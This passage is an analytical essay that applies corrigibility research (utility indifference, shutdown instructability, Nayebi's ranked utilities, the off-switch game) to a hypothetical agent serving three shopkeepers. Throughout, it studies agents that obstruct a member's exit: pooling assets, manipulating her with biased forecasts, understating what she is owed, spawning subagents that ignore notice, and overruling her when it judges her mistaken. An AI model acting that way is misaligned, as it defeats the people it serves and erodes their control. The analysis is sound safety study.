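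If the assets are pooled and Chloe stays, the three payoffs total 213, compared with 200 if she had left. Ana and Ben each gain 11 and Chloe loses 9, so the outcome is not obviously bad for the group. But the agent didn't compare these totals before pooling. It would also pool the assets if Chloe were almost certain to leave for another reason, such as moving to another town. She would then lose 40, and the group would not get the gain.

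Signing the supplier's contract is a bet that nobody will leave. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe an agent whose reward is fixed whenever a coin lands heads. It will bet on tails at any odds, since losing the bet doesn't lower its reward. They call this "effective disbelief" and list it among the things a designer may want, but it is less welcome in a purchasing agent. Suppose the contract charges the remaining shops 50 each when someone leaves. If Chloe leaves, she still gets 40, but Ana and Ben each drop from 80 to 30. Ana, deciding for herself, would sign only if she thought the chance of a departure was below about 2%, while the agent would sign even at 90%. A supplier who understood this could get the agent to accept an exit charge of any size in return for a fraction of a point.

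This neglect does more harm to exit than to shutdown. An operator who presses a shutdown button mainly wants the machine to stop. If the agent has neglected the wiring, the operator will see that the machine is still running and can look for another way to stop it. After pooling, Chloe can still give notice, and the agent will stop acting for her and hand over her whole settlement, but that settlement is now zero. A test of the notice procedure would find no fault, even though her right to leave has lost its value because she has nothing to take with her.

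Pooling also weakens Chloe's position while she stays, because she will now accept any payoff above zero. If the agent finds a deal that gives Ana 18 and takes 15 from Chloe, the stay value rises to 72. Chloe's payoff falls to 16, but she still has no reason to leave.

### Agents that do not recognise notice

The same neglect extends to any agent that the purchasing agent sets up, such as one to run the warehouse. Suppose the standard model treats all the stock as belonging to one customer. A model that recognises notice and can release one shop's goods lowers the stay value by 0.1, so the neutral agent chooses the standard model. Similarly, when it writes its own successor, it leaves out the code for handling notice if that code slows the new version down slightly.

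Making the agent neutral about changes to its subagents' objectives as well does not help. The post *Indifference*, which uses a formalism Armstrong developed with Henrik Åslund, covers groups of agents that are indifferent to changes in each other's reward functions. Such a purchasing agent would not interfere if a member's exit notice changed the warehouse agent's objective, but it would still have no reason to build a warehouse agent that responds to the notice in this way.

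Hudson adds a separate penalty for creating agents that resist changes or fail to pass the property on, and makes it larger than anything the agent could gain by creating one. The proof assumes a known list of the actions that create such agents. Hudson does not fully define these actions, but suggests using the training of a neural network on an incorrigible goal as a rough definition for now.

Armstrong doubts that anyone can separate creating a subagent from making an ordinary decision. *Corrigibility thoughts I* describes an AI that maximises paperclips and may later have to maximise staples. It can buy paperclip company shares that it can never resell, or ones it can later swap for staple company shares. It could also leave its investments to a subagent that either cares only about paperclips or accepts a change to staples. Buying shares it can't resell is equivalent to creating a subagent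 that can't change. Likewise, putting Chloe's stock into a fund that nobody can split is equivalent to giving it to a manager who ignores her notice. A penalty on hiring the manager would not stop the agent from setting up the fund.

### What compensation does secure

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, worked out how much obedience a compensated agent offers. In their model, the agent acts, a human either requests shutdown or doesn't, and the agent acts again. The agent and its subagents then either shut down or keep running. An agent is "shutdown instructable" if it meets three requirements:

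- Obedience: if a request came, for whatever reason, the agent and its subagents would shut down.
- Vigilance: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, it would be better than letting the agent continue.
- Caution: if the agent shut down, the human could expect an outcome no worse than a neutral level, which the model sets at zero.

Carey and Everitt prove that any agent meeting all three conditions benefits the human. They also define a weak version of obedience, which only requires the agent to obey requests that actually arise. If Chloe never gives notice because pooling has made leaving worthless, the agent meets this requirement even if its warehouse agent would have ignored her.

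Compensation secures only the weak version, and only under four conditions (Proposition 16).

| Condition for shutdown | Restated for a member |
|---|---|
| An agent that does its normal work as if no request will come always leaves the human vigilant. | Chloe knows enough to give notice whenever she would be better off leaving. |
| After such work, the agent still has some way to obey. | The agent can still release her and hand over her settlement. |
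| Whatever the agent does, a request remains possible, and so does the absence of one. | Nothing the agent does makes her notice certain or impossible. |
| Whatever the agent does, shutdown leaves the human at zero or above, on average. | Nothing the agent does makes leaving worse for her than a neutral level. |

The proposition assumes these conditions, but the compensating term gives the agent no reason to bring them about. Carey and Everitt's own counterexample violates the vigilance condition. In it, an AI can earn a little normal reward by manipulating a human before the human decides whether to request shutdown. The human prefers shutdown half the time and, unless manipulated, requests it exactly then. A manipulated human sometimes fails to request it. The compensated agent manipulates the human and then obeys whatever instruction it gets. The human's expected utility is −1/4, whereas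 shutting the agent down would have given zero.

The shopkeepers' agent could do the same with its gloomy forecasts. When showing them meant losing 2 points, the neutral agent had no reason to do it. If an insurer pays the shops to circulate its pessimistic report on independent retailers, the agent will send it to Chloe for the money. She may then stay because she misjudges her prospects.

Pooling violates the caution condition. Chloe is still vigilant, since she correctly compares 31 with 0 and stays. The agent is still obedient, since it would let her go. But if her neutral level is the 40 she could once have had outside, leaving now puts her 40 below it. Carey and Everitt require caution because an agent can otherwise avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. Their result for compensated agents assumes that no policy open to the agent violates this condition, so it offers no assurance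 about an agent that can pool. An exit right must therefore keep its value as well as remain available.

### Caring a little about every later objective

In *Corrigibility thoughts I*, Armstrong argues that the agent must care at least a little about every objective it might later receive. Suppose the paperclip AI can get slightly more paperclip shares by destroying the staple company along with most of the world. Its operators will almost certainly turn it into a staple maximiser, so this choice has terrible expected value, but an AI that cares only about paperclips until the change will still make it. Armstrong concludes that the AI must give staples some weight from the beginning, unless its designers accept that extra options can make the expected outcome worse. He warns that the model's boundaries are very unclear.

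A general preference for keeping options open won't protect the value of the exit right. Armstrong compares two plans. The first can end in 100 for paperclips or 100 for staples. The second can end in 101 for paperclips, or anywhere between −1,000,000 and −999,000 for staples. The second plan leaves a wider range of outcomes open but is a disaster for staples. Similarly, a contract could let Chloe leave on any day but charge her 50 whenever she does.

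The later objective needs enough weight to change the agent's choice. In Armstrong's example, an AI that gave staples slightly more than a millionth of the weight of paperclips would refuse to lose a million points on staples to gain one on paperclips. Suppose the shopkeepers' agent maximises a fixed mix of the stay value and the leave value, and the leave value still counts Chloe at one third. Pooling adds 1 to the stay value and takes 13.3 off the leave value, so the agent refuses to pool only if the leave value has more than about 7% of the weight. For the supplier's contract, which takes 16.7 off the leave value, the threshold is about 6%.

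Even a large weight on the agent's objective after Chloe leaves does not protect her, because that objective is to serve Ana and Ben and does not include her settlement. If the fund keeps the 40 she would have taken and splits it between them, they each get 100 after she leaves instead of 80. With her term dropped, the leave value then rises by 13.3. An agent that cares about both its present and its later objective therefore has two reasons to pool. To protect Chloe, the agent has to care about her even though it will stop serving her. It could do this by counting her settlement until she has received it, and nothing of hers after that.

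Carey and Everitt analyse causal indifference, a design they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent considers one world where something forces a shutdown request and another where something prevents one, and it maximises the sum of its scores in the two. Its influence on whether a request occurs doesn't affect this sum, but it still prepares for a request. They prove that the design yields full shutdown instructability if some obedient policy exists and if the agent's best policies are cautious and keep the human vigilant (Proposition 17). Such an agent avoids building subagents that ignore requests. Applied to exit, the design would have to include Chloe's settlement in the score for the world where notice is forced. It also fails on the manipulation counterexample.

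Taylor describes further drawbacks in *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*. The agent gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it knows whether anyone has pressed the button, so Ana and Ben could wait months for a new lease. It also treats the press as unrelated to what people want, so the purchasing agent would accept bets that make sense only if Chloe's notice had nothing to do with her dissatisfaction.

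The weights in the mix also have to stay fixed. *Learning values versus indifference* says that an agent uncertain about its own values has a reason to preserve the process of learning them, but also a reason to manipulate its values. If the weight on the leave value were the agent's current estimate of Chloe's chance of leaving, the agent could raise its score by changing that chance. With a stay value of 70 and a leave value of 66.7, it would again have a reason to make her less likely to leave.

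The members therefore have to choose a weight. At 7%, the agent protects Chloe's settlement from pooling but not from a slightly more profitable scheme. At 50%, it gives up a point of stay value to prevent any larger loss of leave value, even in years when nobody is thinking of leaving, and Ana and Ben bear much of the loss. Soares and colleagues reject preserving an agent's shutdown behaviour "at all costs", because the agent would waste resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down, but they leave open how much it should spend. With a standing floor under the settlement, the members wouldn't have to choose a weight, but they would still have to decide how much the agent may spend on making sure that the floor holds.

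## Exit as a constraint that outranks the joint goals

If the members don't want the agent to weigh Chloe's settlement against profit, they can give it a rule it must follow regardless of profit. Such a rule can take at least four forms.

- A ban on obstructing exit: the agent may do nothing that lowers the chance that Chloe's notice, once she sends it, arrives and takes effect.
- A duty triggered by notice: once Chloe gives notice, the agent must hand over a settlement worth at least 40. Before that, it has no duty to protect the settlement.
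- A standing floor: at every moment, whether or not anyone plans to leave, the settlement that Chloe would receive if she gave notice right then must be worth at least 40.
- A strict ranking: the agent compares actions first by an exit term, here the shortfall of her settlement below 40, and uses the joint goals only to choose between actions that tie.

### Testing the four rules

The third test case, after the pooled fund and the supplier's exit charge, is a plan to make membership unpleasant. Suppose the agent uses the rescaled objective, so that the stay value is 70 and the leave value is 80, and Chloe has an even chance of staying. Delivering her orders late would cut that chance to 30% and lower the stay value to 68. The agent delivers late because doing so raises its expected score from 75 to 76.4.

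| | Pooled assets | Supplier charges Chloe 50 | Late deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on obstruction | Allows | Allows | Allows |
| Triggered duty | Allows until notice | Allows until notice | Allows |
| Standing floor | Forbids | Forbids | Allows |
| Strict ranking | Rejects | Rejects | Allows |

The ban allows pooling because the agent would still receive and obey Chloe's notice to leave. The members could widen the ban to cover anything that makes her less likely to leave, but that would also prevent the agent from finding her a cheaper supplier.

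The triggered duty makes Chloe's notice worse for Ana and Ben, although it looks stronger. Suppose the designers set the leave value at 70, which makes the agent neutral at first. After pooling, the duty obliges the agent to buy replacement stock for Chloe in a hurry, which leaves Ana and Ben worse off by 30 in total. With weights of one third, this lowers the leave value to 60, below the threshold of about 63 that follows from Theorem 1 of Soares and colleagues. The agent now has a reason to avert her notice by showing the gloomy forecasts.

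Giving the duty a higher rank makes this worse. If nobody can raise Chloe's 40 once the assets are in the fund, the agent can avoid a breach only by making sure she never gives notice. An agent that ranks the duty above the joint goals would give up any amount of profit to stop her from giving notice.

A standing floor on Chloe's settlement applies whether or not she gives notice, so stopping her from giving notice does not help the agent comply. The floor rules out the pooled fund, the exit charge on Chloe and a warehouse agent that won't release her stock. Nobody has to decide whether setting up the fund counts as creating a disobedient subagent, because only the size of her settlement matters.

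The floor allows late deliveries, since Chloe can still leave with 40. It also allows the version of the supplier's contract that charges the remaining shops 50 each, although Ana and Ben would then probably pressure her to stay. The members could add a second floor on what the others keep after someone leaves. But almost any bulk discount shrinks when a shop leaves, so they would have to agree on how much loss to allow.

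The strict ranking gives the same answers as the floor in these cases, but it differs when no action can meet the floor. If a fire leaves enough stock for a settlement of 25 at most, a hard constraint forbids every action, while a ranked agent still prefers 25 to 20. The exit term has to stop increasing once the settlement reaches 40. Otherwise, the agent would keep moving Ana's and Ben's assets into Chloe's share.

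A large bonus for keeping the floor cannot replace ranking the floor above the joint goals. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, consider a robot that earns a bonus for following a shutdown instruction and ordinary utility for its tasks. The bonus must exceed whatever the robot could gain by disobeying, and that gain grows with the number of tasks. If the bonus were infinite, good and bad ways of doing a task would both score infinity, so the robot could not tell them apart. They therefore score obedience and task performance separately, and compare task performance only when obedience is equal. In the shopkeepers' case, pooling gains 1 per season, so the gains from 51 seasons would outweigh a bonus of 50.

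Benavoli and colleagues also recommend building the priority in rather than having the robot learn it from examples. If the training data don't record whether the human had asked for shutdown, the robot learns to prefer whichever outcome was more common. An agent trained on records in which most members stayed might likewise learn that members ought to stay.

### Combining a standing floor with the compensating term

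The floor does not rule out late deliveries, but the compensating term already leads the agent to deliver on time, because the agent then rates late deliveries at 68 and prompt ones at 70. With both devices, the agent picks the action with the highest stay value among those that keep Chloe's settlement at 40 or more.

| Does the agent have a reason to… | Compensation only | Floor only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
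| show gloomy forecasts that lose 2 points? | No | Yes, if the leave value is low | No |
| deliver late, losing 2 points? | No | Yes, if the leave value is high | No |
| pool the assets? | Yes | No | No |
| accept an exit charge on Chloe? | Yes | No | No |
| accept a charge on those who remain? | Yes | Only if she is very unlikely to leave | Yes |
| understate what it owes Chloe? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

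The compensating term creates the problem of the charge on those who remain. An uncompensated agent that drops Chloe's term would lower its expected score from 61.7 to 45.5 if it signed while she had an even chance of leaving. A compensated agent ignores that loss and signs.

The agent has an incentive to understate what it owes Chloe both before and after she gives notice. Suppose the agreement entitles her to a third of the shared stock, which is worth 120. If the agent values the stock at 90, it appears to owe her 30 instead of 40. While she is a member, the lower figure lets it put more of her stock into the profitable fund. After she gives notice, it pursues only Ana's and Ben's interests, and each unit it withholds from her goes to them. The compensation is fixed by then, so it does not remove this second incentive.

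Soares and colleagues' objection to penalties also applies to the floor. The agent would still score higher with the pooled fund, so it has a reason to look for assets that satisfy the floor only on paper. An outside valuer would make this harder, but the agent would still have a reason to try.

The floor also does not prevent the gloomy forecasts if an insurer pays for them, so the members need rules about both honesty and money.

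### Nayebi's five ranked utilities

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi combines several such rules in one objective. The setting is an off-switch game in which an AI assistant and a human each see only part of the situation. The assistant can act at once (which disables the switch), propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, and it can send a message along with its choice. If it waits, the human either lets it act or switches it off. Five separate scores, which Nayebi calls heads, rate the result. The proofs cover only the shutdown versions in the middle column below. The right-hand column adapts them to exit.

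| Rank | Head | Possible version for exit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off | Give Chloe a chance to leave before any step that affects her settlement |
| 2 | Switch access: a penalty for any change in the chance that the switch works | Keep her notice working and her settlement above the floor |
| 3 | Truthfulness: +1 if every sentence is true, −1 otherwise | Give true figures for the debt and for her prospects outside |
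| 4 | Low impact: a penalty for the average change in a set of side measures | Avoid steps that nobody can reverse |
| 5 | Task value, between −B and B | Pursue the joint goals |

The agent maximises a weighted sum of these scores, so the ranking is not strict in the earlier sense. The ranking still works because every score is bounded. If B is 1 and the impact penalty is either 0 or −1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 satisfy the paper's conditions. Waiting then scores at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even with a lie, a large impact and the worst task result, while acting without approval scores at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2.

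Theorem 1 shows that in a single round, the best policy always waits, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids impact. Within those limits, it does its task as well as it can. The proof replaces each bad move with a good one and shows that the total score rises. The agent asks for approval because asking earns the most points, so deference is close to an assumption.

A deferential assistant can still do harm. In Nayebi's counterexample, the human approves everything, the action is worth −2 and shutdown is worth −1, so a perfectly corrigible assistant takes the action and produces −2. To rule this out, Nayebi uses Carey and Everitt's conditions of vigilance and caution, and assumes that the design of the game guarantees caution. In the exit version, the standing floor would have to guarantee caution.

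Trained agents only approximate the five heads. Theorem 2 limits the chance of a violation to a constant times the total error, which is the planner's shortfall plus four times the largest scoring error. For the weights above, the constant is about 2.33, so a total error of 0.01 limits the chance of a violation to about 2.3%. The abstract describes the scoring error as mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the largest error across all situations. That is much harder to achieve, because a model that is accurate on average can be badly wrong about something as rare as a departure.

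Theorem 3 covers many rounds and allows the agent to create subagents, which inherit all five heads by definition. Task rewards can now add up over time, the difficulty Benavoli and colleagues describe, so the proof requires an agent that gives little weight to future rewards. According to the appendix, suitable weights exist if the agent values each round at less than about a third of the one before. But that calculation raises the fourth weight while holding the first three fixed, even though each must stay larger than the fourth. The four weights together then exceed four times the fourth, which pushes the limit below one ninth. A purchasing agent that valued next week's profits at a ninth of this week's would evaluate leases poorly. For more patient agents, the paper relies on capping the rewards.

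If the scores and the planning are exact, the chance of a violation stays at zero for any number of rounds. With any error, the bound on that chance loosens quickly as rounds are added. For an agent that values each round at a tenth of the one before, five rounds multiply the one-round term by 11,111. A separate bound on gradual loss of control is never tighter than 99.5% over 100 rounds. As written, the guarantee of net benefit holds only if every safe round has the maximum possible value.

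The single-round result is the easiest to apply to exit. Before pooling, the agent would have to propose the fund, tell Chloe truthfully that her settlement will fall to zero, and wait. She could then leave with her 40. She could not veto the fund, since Ana and Ben could still pool their own assets.

Later rounds are harder to adapt. In the model, shutdown is final, so the proofs don't cover what the agent does to Chloe after she leaves. A head for her settlement would have to stay in place until she has received it. The 2026 workshop version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* adds a side measure that penalises any change to the assistant's own set of values. Chloe's exit removes her goals from the objective, which this measure would count as an impact to avoid, so the design would have to exempt changes that follow a valid notice.

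The five heads may not stop late deliveries either. Late deliveries don't stop Chloe's notice from working, and they don't involve a lie. They count as an impact only if the side measures include something like the health of her shop. A measure of how likely she is to leave would catch them, but it would also penalise the agent for finding her a cheaper supplier.

### What the members can check

All of this assumes that the agent still has the objective its designers gave it. Someone may have altered the agent, possibly another coalition member who wants to keep Chloe's stock. Nayebi proves that no procedure can correctly determine, for every possible altered agent, whether it will ever violate the safety conditions.

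The proof uses the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will eventually stop. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it in the background and misbehaves only if the program stops. A perfect safety checker for agents would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. For exit, the misbehavior could be pooling Chloe's assets, so no checker can determine for every altered agent whether the floor will hold forever.

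This does not rule out proofs about particular agents. Members can insist on a simple design and refuse any modification without its own proof. They can also limit the period they check. Nayebi shows that a test over a fixed number of steps can run in a reasonable time. The test simulates the agent repeatedly and can add random noise for privacy, so it reveals only whether the agent passed. That would suit shopkeepers who don't want to show each other their margins.

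The test is looser than the definition of safety, which requires zero chance of a violation within the period. It passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below one quarter, so an agent that broke the floor in one run out of ten would normally pass. To be 95% sure of catching a fault that occurs once in 1,000 runs, the members would need about 3,000 noise-free runs and would have to fail the agent if it committed even one violation.

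A standing floor is easier to test in simulation than a triggered duty. If the agent pools the assets in the first week, it breaks the floor immediately, and a short simulation can detect this. It breaks the triggered duty only when Chloe leaves, which may be years after any simulation ends.

### The cost of guarding against tiny risks

An agent that ranks one rule above everything else can sacrifice much of its joint goals for a tiny gain on that rule. Suppose the chance that a fire will wipe out Chloe's settlement is one in a million, and extra sprinklers would halve it but lower the joint objective by 30 points. A strictly ranked agent installs the sprinklers and then looks for a way to halve the remaining risk. Since two plans rarely carry exactly the same risk, the agent would hardly ever choose between plans based on the joint goals.

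Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that every theory with absolute priorities faces this difficulty and can respond in three ways. It can forbid any risk of a violation, which rules out almost every action. It can forbid only violations that are certain to happen, but hardly anything is certain, so the agent could pool the assets as long as there was a one-in-a-million chance of getting Chloe's share back out. Or it can set a threshold for acceptable risk, but small risks add up. With a 1% threshold, an agent that judges each contract separately may sign 100 contracts that each have a 0.9% chance of breaking the floor, and the chance that at least one does is about 60%.

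A cap on the total risk would prevent this, but a long enough series of individually safe actions would reach any cap. In Huemer's example, courts convict only when the chance of innocence is a thousandth of the limit, yet over millions of trials they are almost certain to punish somebody innocent. An agent with a total cap of 1% could sign only about 100 contracts with a risk of 0.01% each in its whole existence.

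The members might limit the risk to each person instead. Huemer objects that such a limit would forbid a soldier to take a 10.1% risk of killing one innocent person, but would let the soldier destroy one of ten cities chosen at random, because nobody in them faces a risk above 10%. Under a similar limit, a joint agent with 20 members could pick one at random and wipe out that member's settlement. Each member would face a risk of only 5%, although one of them would certainly lose everything.

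Smith defends strict priority in *How to Model Lexical Priority* by keeping separate scores for separate kinds of value and letting the decision-maker ignore risks below a very low threshold. Smith's approach builds on Chad Lee-Stronach's *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), which argues that theories with strict priorities can give satisfactory guidance in risky situations. Lee-Stronach leaves negligible outcomes out of the model, while Smith includes them and discounts them at the moment of decision, so that new evidence can make them count again. Under Smith's approach, the purchasing agent could ignore the small chance that a financially sound wholesaler will fail, and take it seriously once the wholesaler starts paying late.

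The effect of such a threshold depends on how finely the agent divides up the possibilities. A 1% risk of fire in a warehouse with 1,000 shelves can also be described as 1,000 separate risks of 0.001%, each of a fire starting on a particular shelf. An agent that ignored each of these would ignore the whole risk of fire. Smith accepts that such thresholds can make the theory unstable, and proposes to define negligible risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, whatever its probability. Under that definition, the agent could not gamble with Chloe's stock just because the odds of losing were tiny, since a losing draw in a fair lottery is no more abnormal than any other. But the members would then have to agree on what counts as normal in their trade.

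Benavoli and colleagues reply that a shutdown instruction is much clearer than a rule like "do not kill", and that people can prepare the surroundings for it, as airlines do by having a pilot ready when the autopilot switches off. This reply works for Chloe's notice, which is just as clear, but less well for her settlement, whose value depends on prices, fires and wholesalers.

Preparation can help there too. If an outside trustee holds Chloe's 40, the agent's everyday decisions cannot affect it, so they all score the same on the exit term and the agent chooses among them by the joint goals. Huemer notes that a rule that refuses all risk is more plausible when it covers only things that many actions have no chance of doing. But the group cannot use the money while the trustee holds it.

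Huemer prefers to replace strict priority with a large but finite weight. If a breach of the floor counted as a loss of 1,000 points, the agent would give up as much as 10 points to avoid a 1% risk, but only a thousandth of a point to avoid a risk of one in a million. This stops the runaway spending on sprinklers, but it also lets a sufficiently profitable scheme outweigh the protection of Chloe's settlement, which the floor was meant to prevent. For a small group, the most workable arrangement may be to have a trustee hold most of the settlement and to use a finite weight to protect the rest.

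### Floors for groups of members

An agent with a single operator has only one claim to meet, so its designers don't have to check whether several claims can be met together. In a coalition, members can leave in groups, and guaranteeing every group a minimum may require more than the coalition has. Benavoli and colleagues leave settings with several humans, and coalition-based solutions, to later work.

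Suppose the three shopkeepers make 120 together, and any two of them could make 100 on their own. To protect every pair, the agent must reserve at least 100 for Ana and Ben between them, and the same for Ana and Chloe and for Ben and Chloe. Adding these up counts each person's share twice, so twice the total must be at least 300. The total must therefore be at least 150, which is 30 more than the three make together.

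In economics, the "core" is the set of divisions that no subgroup could improve on by leaving. Here the core is empty because an equal split gives each pair 80, less than the 100 a pair can get by leaving, and any other split gives some pair even less. If Ana and Ben leave and take 50 each, Chloe can offer Ana 60 to join her and keep 40. Ben can then offer Chloe an even split of 50 each, and so on.

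Ranking the floors higher or adding a compensating term cannot make up the missing 30. If the floors are a hard constraint, no division is permissible. An agent that instead ranks the floors above the joint goals can only choose which pairs fall short and by how much.

The agent can still guarantee a floor for each individual. If each shopkeeper could make 30 alone, the three floors take up 90 of the 120, and they could be as high as 40 each. With floors of 45, the agent could pay any one member who left, but not all three in the same week. The agent could also guarantee each pair up to 80, but any two shopkeepers could make 100 on their own, so they would still gain by leaving together.

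## Whether uncertainty about members' wishes makes the agent let them go

The compensating term and the standing floor both restrain an agent that would otherwise hold members in or push them out. Other researchers try to give the agent its own reason to accept being stopped. Their agent tries to do what people want, but it is unsure what that is and treats their decisions as evidence. If this reasoning carried over to exit, the agent would let Chloe go because it would take her notice as evidence that she was better off elsewhere.

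### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action worth U to the human, where U may be positive or negative. It moves first and has the same three options as Nayebi's assistant. Acting without asking yields U, and switching itself off yields 0. If it proposes the action and waits, the payoff is U if the human allows the action and 0 if the human switches the robot off.

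The robot receives the same payoff as the human, but only the human knows U, the payoff from the action. A rational human allows the action if U is at least zero and switches the robot off otherwise, so waiting gives the robot the good outcomes without the bad ones. By Theorem 1, waiting is never worse than acting immediately or switching itself off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

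In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. An AI assistant is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, and believes the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely. Booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks first, she approves 60% of the time, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

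The result depends on the link between the human's choice and U. If lightning switched the robot off at random, the shutdown would be no evidence of whether the action was good, and the robot would do better to choose for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their uncertain robot, which has a positive reason to keep its switch working, with the agent of Soares and colleagues, which is at best neutral about its switch.

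### The same game with Chloe's notice

In a version of this game about exit, the robot's action is to keep Chloe in the group, and leaving is worth 0 to her. Staying is worth 30 to her with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3, and only she knows which. Her exit lowers Ana and Ben's combined payoff by L. The agent maximises the sum of all three payoffs, each with a weight of 1.

If the agent blocks her exit, the expected total is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × 20 = 15. If it lets her choose, she stays in the good case and leaves in the bad one, so the expected total is 0.7 × 30 − 0.3 × L. The difference between the two is

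gain from letting her choose = 0.3 × (20 − L)

When L is 0, the agent gains 6 by letting her choose, as the original theorem predicts. When L is 30, letting her choose would lose it 3, so it blocks her.

In the original game, the operator and the robot share one payoff, so the robot learns from the operator's use of the switch that its action is bad by its own objective. From Chloe's notice, the joint agent learns only that staying is bad for her. Her payoff is one of three terms in its objective, and the total can still be higher if she stays. If all three shopkeepers wanted to leave, their notices would be evidence about the whole objective. The game therefore supports efficient exits, in which the leaver gains more than the others lose, but not an unconditional right to leave. In the first example of the three shopkeepers, Chloe gained 10 by leaving while Ana and Ben lost 20 between them,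 so this agent would have kept her in even if it had been certain that she wanted to go.

Making the agent more doubtful about whether Chloe is happy does not make it more willing to let her leave. The probability that she is unhappy, 0.3, multiplies the whole bracket, so it changes the size of the gain or loss but never its sign. With L at 30, raising that probability to 0.6 doubles the agent's gain from blocking her, from 3 to 6. The agent's choice depends instead on how badly off she might be. If she could lose 40 by staying, the agent would gain 3 by letting her choose.

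The agent may also have a reason to remove her if her exit would benefit Ana and Ben. When their gain exceeds 30, the agent does best by removing her without asking, even if she would rather stay. It leaves the decision to her only when L is between −30 and 20.

All of this assumes that the agent still counts what Chloe gets after she leaves. Suppose she would get 40 outside, so staying gives her either 70 or 20. If the agent drops her term from its objective when she leaves, then even with L at 0 it expects 49 from letting her choose and 55 from keeping her in. If she chose to leave, the agent would learn that she is better off outside, but the 40 she gets there would not count toward its score.

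### A fee equal to the others' loss

One way to remove the agent's reason to block Chloe is to charge her a fee of L when she leaves and pay it to Ana and Ben. Her departure then leaves them no worse off, and she goes only if she would lose more by staying than by paying the fee.

| Others' loss L | Hold her in | Let her choose, no fee | Let her choose, fee of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 21 | 21 |
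| 10 | 15 | 18 | 18 |
| 20 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 30 | 15 | 12 | 15 |

With the fee, letting Chloe choose is never worse than holding her in, even if the members have unequal weights, because Ana and Ben break even and Chloe leaves only when she gains. If her exit benefits Ana and Ben, they pay her their gain under the same rule, which also removes the agent's reason to push her out. For example, if they gain 40, she would take the money and leave, although staying is worth 30 to her.

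When L is 30, however, the agent lacks a reason to block Chloe only because the fee already keeps her in, and she loses 20 by staying. Uncertainty about her wishes gives the agent a reason to respect a right to leave at full cost, but not a right to leave for free.

The fee also has to equal L. If L is 30 but the fee is only 15, Chloe leaves in the bad case, the total falls, and the agent again has a reason to block her. Ana and Ben, who receive the fee, gain by overstating their loss, a familiar problem with exit fees in human groups. The standing floor may also prevent the agent from charging the full L. If Chloe must keep at least 40 after the fee, the agent can charge that much only when her share is worth at least 40 + L.

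### When the agent thinks Chloe may be mistaken

A rational human never presses the off switch by mistake, but a toddler might, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer its passenger one. They model milder errors with a human who usually chooses correctly when the stakes are high and often errs when they are low. The robot then has more reason to wait for the human when it is more uncertain about U, the action's value to the human, and when the human's choices follow U more closely. It has less reason to wait when it already strongly favors one choice and the human is likely to overrule it.

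Agrawal and colleagues derive an exact threshold for this model. If the agent's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the agent waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

where β measures how error-prone the human is. If β is 10, a choice with 10 points at stake goes wrong about 27% of the time.

Suppose the agent thinks staying is worth 10 to Chloe on average, with a standard deviation of 20 (a variance of 400), and that nobody else would lose from her exit. If β is 10, the threshold is 20 and the agent lets her decide, but if β is 25, the threshold falls to 8 and the agent overrules her. If others would lose from her exit, the agent also subtracts their loss multiplied by the chance that she leaves, which makes the test stricter. So an agent that rates Chloe as a poor judge of her own interests has a reason to ignore her notice, and the members may never see that rating.

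*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular model of error. It shows that for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that this analysis unrealistically treats an irrational human as someone who tries to minimise their own utility. In their version of the game, the human sends preferences as messages and the robot learns from them. The robot still stays under supervision when the human is fully rational, but when the human's rationality is limited, it must explicitly represent its own uncertainty to do so. A system that produces only a single best guess about what people want does not meet this requirement.

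Benavoli and colleagues point out that someone choosing between options she cannot compare may give different answers on different days, and that the robot will treat this as irrationality. Chloe, for example, may be unable to rank the independence of running her own shop against the income she gets from the group. If she gives notice in March, withdraws it in April and gives it again in May, an agent that can explain inconsistent choices only as errors will treat her notice as weak evidence of what she wants.

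Making the agent extremely uncertain could make it more willing to let members go, but would probably make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this idea with a designer who programs a robot for unknown customers. The robot receives a noisy signal of what its customer wants. It was most useful when it was exactly as uncertain as the signal and the designer's general knowledge of customers justified. More uncertainty than that made it more willing to wait but less useful. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from, and a purchasing agent has thousands.

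### Misleading signals

Neth shows that a small chance of error can be enough to make an agent stop deferring. Suppose the hotel is worth anything from −10 to 90, so that booking at once is worth 40 on average and asking a perfectly reliable user is worth 40.5. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being wrong, the assistant does better to book without asking. The error might come from a noisy phone line, self-deception or a deliberate lie.

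Chloe's case is more robust because the agent is less sure about her to begin with. If nobody else loses by her exit, the agent lets her choose as long as her signal is wrong no more than 22% of the time. With L at 10, that limit falls to just under 10%. With L at 20 or more, the agent doesn't let her choose even if her signal is perfect.

The agent may also listen to a member who wants to leave and then refuse to let her go. Neth points out that learning someone's answer is different from deferring to it, because an agent that defers can no longer ignore the answer. With an error rate of 2%, the assistant in the hotel example would be willing to listen to the user but would make the booking whatever the user said. Likewise, with L at 30, the shopkeepers' agent could ask Chloe whether she is unhappy, learn that she is losing 20, and keep her anyway, so a consultation procedure is poor evidence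 of an exit right.
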